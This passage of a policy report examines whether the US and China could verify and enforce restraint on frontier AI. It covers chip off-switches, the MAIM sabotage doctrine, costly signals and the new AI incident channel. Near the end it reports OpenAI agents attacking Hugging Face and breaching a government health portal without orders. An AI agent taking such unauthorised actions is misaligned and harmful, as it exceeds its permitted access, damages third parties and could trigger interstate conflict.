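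The supporters think the size of a frontier training run makes cheating very difficult. They estimate that to get significantly beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world throughout that it was using them for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The argument is strong for the first years of a pause but weakens as training becomes more efficient. The three researchers accept this and say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast efficiency improves.

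Their plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other has paused. In this report's terms, both would be security seekers. If one of them preferred a race, it could refuse to sign. The researchers think outsiders could then slow it down but would struggle to impose a pause on a superpower.

### What is ready

| Tool | What it might miss | State of development in late 2026 |
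|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Small or dispersed sites | In use, though not for an AI agreement |
| Sales and tax records | Smuggled chips and secret military purchases | The records exist, but no international register does |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Sites nobody has declared | Familiar from nuclear inspections |
| Location checks | Old chips and uncooperative owners | Early versions |
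| Repeating declared work | Training on spare capacity | Research, with no known prototype that is strict enough |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Chips made before the rule | Designs |
| Inference-only chips | Training on the existing stock | One small commercial example, nothing at frontier scale |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Loyal staff in a secret state programme | Available now |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes an off-switch that stops a chip from working without a valid licence. To license the chip, an authority uses a secret digital key to sign a random number that the chip generates. The chip then checks the signature with circuits that nobody can reprogram. The number is long enough that an owner has practically no chance of reusing an old licence. The authority could respond to an open breach very quickly by ceasing to issue licences, but rival states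 would first have to agree on who held the key.

Governments could begin with the cruder tools. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could always switch off a data centre and monitor it to ensure it stayed off, which requires no new technology. The owner would lose all income from permitted work, so this fallback would make a pause far more expensive. Better workload checks would mainly reduce that cost. Companies' reports on themselves don't replace outside verification, according to the United Nations brief.

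### How much doubt is acceptable

No combination of these tools will make cheating impossible, so governments will have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley compares this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Moscow saw inspectors as potential spies. Scientists couldn't calculate the correct number, because the choice was a political judgement about risk. The two sides never agreed on one, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

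Opponents of the test ban also raised a valid technical concern that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Some critics assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the treaty, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. An AI agreement would invite the same kind of dispute over efficiency gains. Using published estimates, a critic could assume a 60-fold annual gain and conclude that a hidden cluster needs five days, while a supporter could assume a threefold gain and conclude that it needs three months.

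Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder, a possibility Vaynman raised earlier in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). An AI system that detects a forbidden training run could also combine inspection data with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to work out a laboratory's plans. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to ask for more access. The state must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from the data it hands over today.

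He suggests designing each check to reveal only whether the inspected state is complying, and letting that state see what inspectors have collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to limit leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but not in a whole system that faces a hostile state. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance without limiting them, which is much milder than a pause. Even then, he doubts that a leader would join if it expected its lead to become permanent.

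Experienced negotiators are sceptical for other reasons. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, reported in October 2026 that the arms-control negotiators they interviewed don't expect a US-China treaty on AI. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly with each other after an AI disaster with a large death toll. He also said that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The interviews are useful evidence of professional opinion, but ratification is an obstacle only for a treaty. A deal between leaders would avoid it but wouldn't make verification any easier.

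So far the two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes verification or enforcement. Technical work can proceed before they agree on more. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and that the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted many of their ideas. He wants a similar effort for AI, with much shorter cycles, in which governments, chip makers and independent scientists test what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. If Harris is right about how a deal will come about, leaders may have only weeks to choose their methods and would have to rely on those the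 tests had already shown to work.

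## Enforcing restraint with threats, and reassuring those who comply

A state may cheat even when it expects to be caught, if it doubts that its rivals will respond. Some strategists would therefore back restraint in AI with a threat to sabotage any project that could give one state dominance. Others think this threat is more likely to start a war than to prevent one, and would put more effort into reassuring states that comply.

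### What deterrence requires

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit behind the draft superintelligence agreement, lists the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on the best-known sabotage plan. The state making the threat must draw a line that its rival has to cross on the way to the forbidden act, and must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state is able and willing to carry out the threat, and that it would lose more than it gained. The rival's leaders must also care enough about such losses and gains to change course.

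American efforts to deter an invasion of Taiwan easily meet some of these conditions. Washington doesn't say exactly how it would respond, but the implied red line is a large-scale attack, which nobody could miss. Arming Taiwan makes an invasion less likely to succeed (deterrence by denial), and sanctions would make China regret even a successful one (deterrence by punishment). MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment.

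The rival needs to fear the penalty, but it also needs assurance that it won't be harmed or exploited if it complies. If Beijing believed Taiwan would become formally independent no matter how long China waited, it would have less reason to hold back, even if it took the American threat seriously.

### A state that expects to lose by waiting

Suppose a state that tries to break out of an AI agreement has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would be worth 60 to it, and a 70% chance of failing and suffering a penalty of 40. Its expected payoff from trying is −10. It will comply if doing so preserves its present position, worth 0. But if it expects compliance to leave it far behind, at −30, it will try to break out, even though the penalty and its chances of success are the same. To stop it, its rivals would have to raise the penalty to about 70 or convince it that compliance will leave it above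 −10.

Japan's leaders reasoned this way in 1941. The United States had cut off their oil that summer, and their navy expected to run out of fuel within about two years, while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. Few Japanese commanders were confident of winning a long war, but they thought their chances would get worse, so Japan attacked in December. Japan could have sought relief from the embargo by withdrawing from China, and its refusal to do so helped make waiting look hopeless.

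A security seeker could become just as desperate if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Throttling a rival's chips to make it negotiate could have this effect if the rival doubted that the restrictions would ever end. In July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published an argument that a country which loses the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes. Leaders who accepted this argument might feel less desperate.

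### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which sets out a plan to enforce restraint by threat. The plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

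The rivals would have two motives for stopping a state from building a superintelligence. The state could use it to dominate them, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The second motive doesn't depend on the state's aims, so even a government that trusted the state might want to stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because nobody could verify it. They expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first because, like Katzke and Futerman, they think China might attack it.

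Their plan sets out a ladder of ways to disable a project, rising from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Governments would discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody mistook a limited step for the start of a war. Governments would also build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow some inspection so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. AI inspectors might eventually examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied.

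They say this standoff already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. They expect it to last for some years but not indefinitely, and to give states a reason to accept verification.

Their historical evidence is mixed. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which shows how far fear of a rival's new weapon can push a government. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether China would attack an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one.

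### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival judges to be close to dominance or loss of control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables the project |
| What keeps the threat credible | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to sabotage |
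| If a government waits too long | It can still retaliate | It may no longer be able to act |
| If a government acts on a false alarm | It starts a nuclear war | It attacks a project that posed no threat |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney test MAIM against seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find that it lacks a clear line, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They also doubt that sabotage would be nearly as reliable as a nuclear strike.

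Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to pre-emption. A state that wants to stop a rival's project doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage can also discourage a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

The answer is fair, but it also means that MAIM lacks the assured retaliation that allowed nuclear powers to be patient. A Cold War government that received a missile warning could wait for confirmation, because its submarines could retaliate even after an attack. A government that relies on MAIM can't wait safely, since a rival's completed superintelligence might prevent it from responding. In a February 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War for this reason. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being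 able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI thinks this is about as late as a government could react. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, and its share could rise for years without any one month looking like the start of a recursion. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance, even though developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

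Another difficulty is how states would obtain the information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that threatening sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this argument is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspections.

Spies who rely on counting facilities may also be misled. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres reveal little about new algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's release of R1 had surprised them. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too short for an intelligence agency to follow, and that a state watching a dozen laboratories can easily miss the one that matters. The spying that MAIM requires also looks much like the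 theft of industrial secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to act. If it were quicker, states could agree on an earlier line. They also deny that a line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has brought down the American power grid.

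An attack on the power grid is easier to deter than a recursion, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone and the only uncertainty is how much damage would provoke a response. A rival might not notice a recursion at all. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Other states could see a breach far more easily, but they would have to threaten an attack over a building that did not yet contain anything dangerous, and a rival might reasonably doubt that they meant it.

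### Whether the threat is believable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its project loses roughly as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage is the only penalty, a state has little to lose by continuing its project.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, which would have to spend 10 on an attempt to build it, and its rivals would stop 80% of attempts. The state would expect to gain 20 and spend 10, so it would try. Its rivals could deter it only by stopping more than 90% of attempts.

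MIRI doubts that they could stop so many. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay reports that sabotage slowed both sides without halting either in the AI war games its author has seen, although it admits the sample is small. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons.

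Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise instead how concentrated the industry is. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to bury, and they think powerful states could block its supply chains for months or years. This would hurt, but developers would keep the chips they had already installed. They also argue that sabotage would be useful even if it only delayed a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might turn to less risky methods. On this account, MAIM could slow a rival by force but would not reliably deter it. To deter a state that is willing to accept delay, its rivals would probably have to threaten things other than its AI projects, and MIRI considers such punishment much more likely to lead to a wider war.

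The target could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning as evidence that vague threats can deter, but a warning that deters attacks on the power grid might also deter China from sabotaging a large American data centre.

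The threat may become more believable as attitudes change. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### The pressure to strike early

Suppose that a conflict over sabotage would do a state 20 units of harm, and domination by its rival would do it 100. If sabotage would work, the state should attack whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that the rival's project will lead to domination. If it attacks at exactly 20%, four out of five of its attacks will hit projects that would not have led to domination. If domination would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2%, so weaker evidence could justify an attack as the danger from superintelligence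 grows.

In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Each government would also know the other was making the same calculation, so it might attack because it expected to be attacked. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. They think an agreed escalation ladder and better information would at least make the sabotage more orderly.

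They are right that fear of a rival's project doesn't depend on a doctrine. But their measures for calming that fear, including inspections and discussions about where the red lines are, need cooperation, which is in short supply. They acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. With those added, MAIM looks more like an arms-control agreement with sabotage as the penalty than an alternative to one.

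### Whether it would restrain a revisionist

One clear advantage of MAIM is that other states don't have to trust a revisionist state or determine its aims. They would watch what it was building and disable anything too dangerous. If they could do this reliably, its ambitions would hardly matter.

If they could do it only some of the time, its ambitions would matter a lot. In the example above, a state that valued superintelligence at 100 needed a better than 10% chance of success to justify an attempt. A revisionist that valued it at 400 would try with any chance above 2.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM requires rational actors, but a rational revisionist could find the gamble worth taking. MIRI doubts that either Washington or Beijing is satisfied enough with its position for the scheme to be stable. MAIM would tend to preserve the present balance of power, and Wildeford and Delaney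 think the United States might also be unwilling to give up a bid for dominance.

A revisionist state that was behind in AI could also use MAIM as cover for theft, because MAIM's escalation ladder counts stealing a model as covert sabotage. The state could describe each American advance as a bid for dominance, steal the model, and claim that it was only keeping the balance. The United States would struggle to tell whether the state had revisionist aims or was acting out of fear for its own security.

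The scheme would also reveal little about a rival's aims. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that fortified its projects and rejected talks despite repeated warnings and limited sabotage would confirm its belligerent intentions. But a security seeker would also want to protect its data centres from a country that had just sabotaged one. Treating such precautions as proof of aggression is the central mistake in the spiral model.

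A status-quo state might also hesitate to carry out its threat because it has more to lose from a war, much as France held back in 1936. Like other threats, MAIM would probably work better against a jackal, which has limited aims, than against a wolf.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
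- The United States would greatly improve its intelligence on other countries' AI and on accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its data centres, infrastructure and society much harder to disrupt.

He considers the last part the most important. If an attacker could never be sure of disabling its victim or escaping retaliation, neither side would gain much by striking first. Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), offer a related plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict, without disrupting American progress.

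Resilient Equilibrium restrains attacks but not AI development, because two countries that each invest heavily enough to avoid falling behind are still racing. Mazarr also wants to hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI system, which would make an attack less tempting but a pause harder for inspectors to verify. And because supporters of MAIM treat fortified data centres as a sign of a bid for dominance, two governments that followed different strategies could badly misread each other.

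### Whether AI advantage will arrive gradually

Mazarr's strategy depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would still have to make its inventions, which could take years. No country would therefore suddenly find that its rival had become unbeatable.

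Some evidence supports Mazarr. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI advanced at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025, with China only about six months behind. Mazarr also predicted that the first serious incidents, possibly within months, would include AI models causing harm spontaneously. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents later that year fit this prediction.

But small steps can still come quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years at the old pace. The tenfold figure is a guess, because nobody has seen AI fully take over its own development, but the industry's open letter on pacing said companies might be close to automating AI research.

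Uneven progress can also be dangerous. A country that used AI to locate all of its rival's missile submarines could undermine nuclear deterrence even if it led in nothing else. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes conflicting views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. Mazarr's premise is most convincing for weapons that need sensors, factories and years of trials, and weaker for cyberweapons, which a state could copy and use as soon as they worked.

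He accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts. If leaders came to believe a single threshold would decide the contest, they might act rashly even if they were wrong. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, where using AI matters as much as having the best model. Resilient Equilibrium depends on them continuing to see it that way.

### Costly signals

An aggressive state can make promises as easily as a peaceful one, so a leading state that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to do something an aggressive state would avoid. Andrew Kydd, in his theory of trust, calls this a costly signal. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet leader who planned to intimidate western Europe would have been very reluctant to give up those troops, and Kydd argues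 that gestures like this persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

Suppose such a gesture wins trust worth 5 to any state that makes it. A security seeker loses 2 by making it, but a greedy state loses 8 because it had planned to use the troops. Only the security seeker gains overall, so other states can infer that a state making the gesture is a security seeker.

Superintelligence could make the signal unreliable. If a greedy state could use its rivals' trust to finish a superintelligence undisturbed, that trust might be worth 50 to it, and it would readily give up 8 to gain it. A larger sacrifice might not help, since one big enough to deter the greedy state could deter the security seeker first.

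### Demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could deal with this problem. They use "restraint" to mean that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if its AI gave it the power to do so. The term refers to how a leader would use its lead, not to a limit on AI development. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal intended to make a rival less likely to start a preventive war.

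| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a programme that shows good faith |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

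In one model, a leading state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival must decide whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. Sunk and instalment costs don't reassure the rival because the leader bears them whatever it does later, so they don't change its incentives once it has the advantage. An aggressive leader would accept the costs, wait until it had the advantage and then attack.

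Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, because even an aggressive leader then keeps its promise. Aggressive and non-aggressive leaders make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's aims, but it is still safe. The signal reveals aims only under narrower conditions, such as when an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than gain the advantage and leave it unused.

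A large enough penalty may be impossible to arrange. A state that could dominate the world might not care about its reputation, and a financial penalty that seems enormous today could seem trivial after AI had transformed its economy. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because governments change. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or power might change the president's aims. With the losses used earlier, 20 for a conflict and 100 for domination, a rival should hold back only if it sees at most a 20% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive.

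### Guarantees and their limits

The United States could try to make aggression impossible, not just harmful to the aggressor, for instance by using the kind of AI mentioned earlier that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. But someone could retrain such an AI, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret models existed. Even a model that kept to its limits might help design a successor without them, or invent something for peaceful use that the armed forces later turned into a weapon.

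Ordinary institutions could help a little. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution, and Congress could require consultation before any first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter, since a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and so might not have applied to an automated attack that was over in an hour. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

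Patell and Guest discuss three more speculative ideas. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could arrange for some important assets to shut down automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they aren't sure that it should.

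They are more hopeful when they relax the assumption that the rival is certain of the danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and an 80% chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese government. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of disaster, which is above the 20% at which an attack makes sense. If American reassurance cut the last figure from 80% to 50%, the total would fall to 15% and China would hold back. If China were certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would leave the danger at 50%, well above the threshold. Reassurance would also be easier if China expected any American advantage to be temporary, since the promises would have to last only until China caught up.

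This favours starting early, while rivals are still unsure that superintelligence will be decisive. It also means that American officials make their government's promises harder to believe when they tell the public that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world.

### What a revisionist could do with each assurance

| Assurance | A revisionist that gives it could | A revisionist that receives it could |
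|---|---|---|
| A promise to respect other states' sovereignty | Keep it until it has a decisive lead | Demand further promises that go well beyond sovereignty |
| A pledge not to attack AI programmes | Prepare sabotage in secret | Pursue dominance with less fear of interference |
| Access for inspectors | Show them only its innocent sites | Collect secrets and a list of targets |
| Chips held abroad | Keep a hidden reserve at home, or seize the chips back | Press the host to cut off access |
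| AI models that refuse to help with aggression | Retrain them in secret | Take more risks against a rival with fewer options |
| Weapons that fire only in defence | Fake an attack to unlock them | Trick them into staying locked during a real attack |

The pledge not to attack AI programmes is probably the most useful of these to a revisionist, because it removes the main danger to a secret sprint without requiring the revisionist to do anything others can check. The United States could make its own pledge conditional, so that it lapsed if China closed its largest data centres to inspectors, and China could do the same. A revisionist would then have to choose between secrecy and protection from attack. But a security seeker with military secrets to hide would face the same choice. The inspections in Iraq showed that a government may choose secrecy even when it has no forbidden weapons.

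## Limited steps and slowing down without an agreement

Some restraints on AI need no inspectors, because a state would keep them whatever its rival did. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, calls them self-enforcing in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for a pause and should adopt these restraints instead. The two governments have taken some steps in this direction since 2024. Some American analysts argue that the United States could slow its own AI development without an agreement with China.

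### Rules a state would keep anyway

Amir's main example is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force. An army whose weapons can escalate a fight by themselves endangers itself first, so it has reason to keep the rule even if its enemy doesn't.

Suppose that weapons that fire without human approval gain a state 3 units through faster reactions and lose it 5, on average, through accidents. The state is then 2 units better off requiring human approval, whatever its rival does. A security seeker therefore needs no confidence in its rival, unlike in the earlier model, where it needed some because it stood to lose if the rival cheated.

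In a real war the rival's choice might well matter. If enemy drones react in a second and an officer needs a minute, speed could be worth 8 instead of 3, and the state would abandon the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The rule is more secure for nuclear weapons, because a country whose missile submarines would survive an attack has time to wait for a human decision.

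Amir also counts crisis communication as self-enforcing. A hotline fits his definition less well, because it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A revisionist state gives up much less under rules like these than under a pause. A pause would preserve a balance of power that the state wants to change, whereas a rule on human authorisation only stops it from starting a war by accident. Even a government that plans to conquer its neighbour wants to avoid that, because it wants to decide when to attack. It could keep the rule and still use AI to plan the invasion, select the targets and guide the missiles, provided an officer gave the order. It and its rivals could also keep training more capable models, so the rule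 would not reduce the danger of losing control of those models.

Amir hopes that both sides will build a track record by keeping such rules, and that this record can lead to deeper cooperation. But it would be weak evidence of peaceful aims, because a greedy state would keep a self-enforcing rule about as readily as a security-seeking state would.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI. American and Chinese experts had already held unofficial ones. As Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* recounts, the experts agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also needed a glossary, because the two teams sometimes meant different things by the same term.

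American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised export controls.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. The Lima statement is close to self-enforcing, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. But it covers only the final decision, and AI could still mislead the person making it, for example by generating false evidence of an attack. War on the Rocks repeats a claim that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because an AI system had produced a false intelligence report.

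AI returned to the official agenda in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. According to the Securities Times' *商务部* (2026), Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said on 24 September that the two countries' economic teams had held their first AI dialogue within those negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks. They also negotiate tariffs, which makes it easier for either side to link AI safety to trade.

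Xi was in Washington that week for a state visit. The two governments announced that they would continue the AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

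Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Biden and Xi's Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima commitment was in writing, and VOA reports that no written statement from Shenzhen included the new one.

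### How the two accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting, as announced in September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Reporting channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in any major military operation | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

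The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing systems far beyond human ability. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese text of the September agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses only "AI".

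The accounts of Shenzhen differ in substance. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions human control of AI but no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington hasn't explained how much human involvement would be enough either. A commander might have to confirm each strike, or might approve a whole operation once and leave the individual strikes to machines. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

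An understanding this vague could lead to a dispute later. If China launched a swarm of drones that chose their own targets after an officer had approved the mission, Washington might think China had broken its promise, while Beijing might believe it had kept the only promise it made.

The presidents also disagreed publicly about AI rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call does not show that China is ready for a pause. Coordination on safety requires China to give up very little, and it suits a government that wants to appear more responsible than its rival.

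It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting happened. If it did, the silence suggests a modest result, though governments sometimes keep useful talks quiet.

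### What confidence-building measures can do

The dialogue and the incident channel don't limit anyone's AI. War on the Rocks points out that they wouldn't restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and proposes judging both steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary.

During the Cold War, such measures sometimes worked between countries that agreed on little else. The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 so that neither superpower would misread the other's moves. In 1972 the two navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required captains to keep a safe distance and not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships. It didn't limit the number of ships, and the navies went on shadowing each other.

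A channel for AI incidents could help in much the same way. An AI agent that attacks computers abroad without orders may look just like a foreign government's cyberattack. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an Australian statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks such unauthorised access would be a likely reason to send an alert. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation from Washington that nobody had ordered the attack could stop Beijing from retaliating.

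The channel can't work until each government knows what its own companies are doing. Triolo says each would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Public statements don't settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

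A hotline does little against a state that means to do harm. In October 2016 Barack Obama used a channel to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about Russia's deliberate interference in the American election. A revisionist state could even use an AI incident channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. The other side would have to check that explanation against its own evidence, which might delay its response by a few crucial hours.

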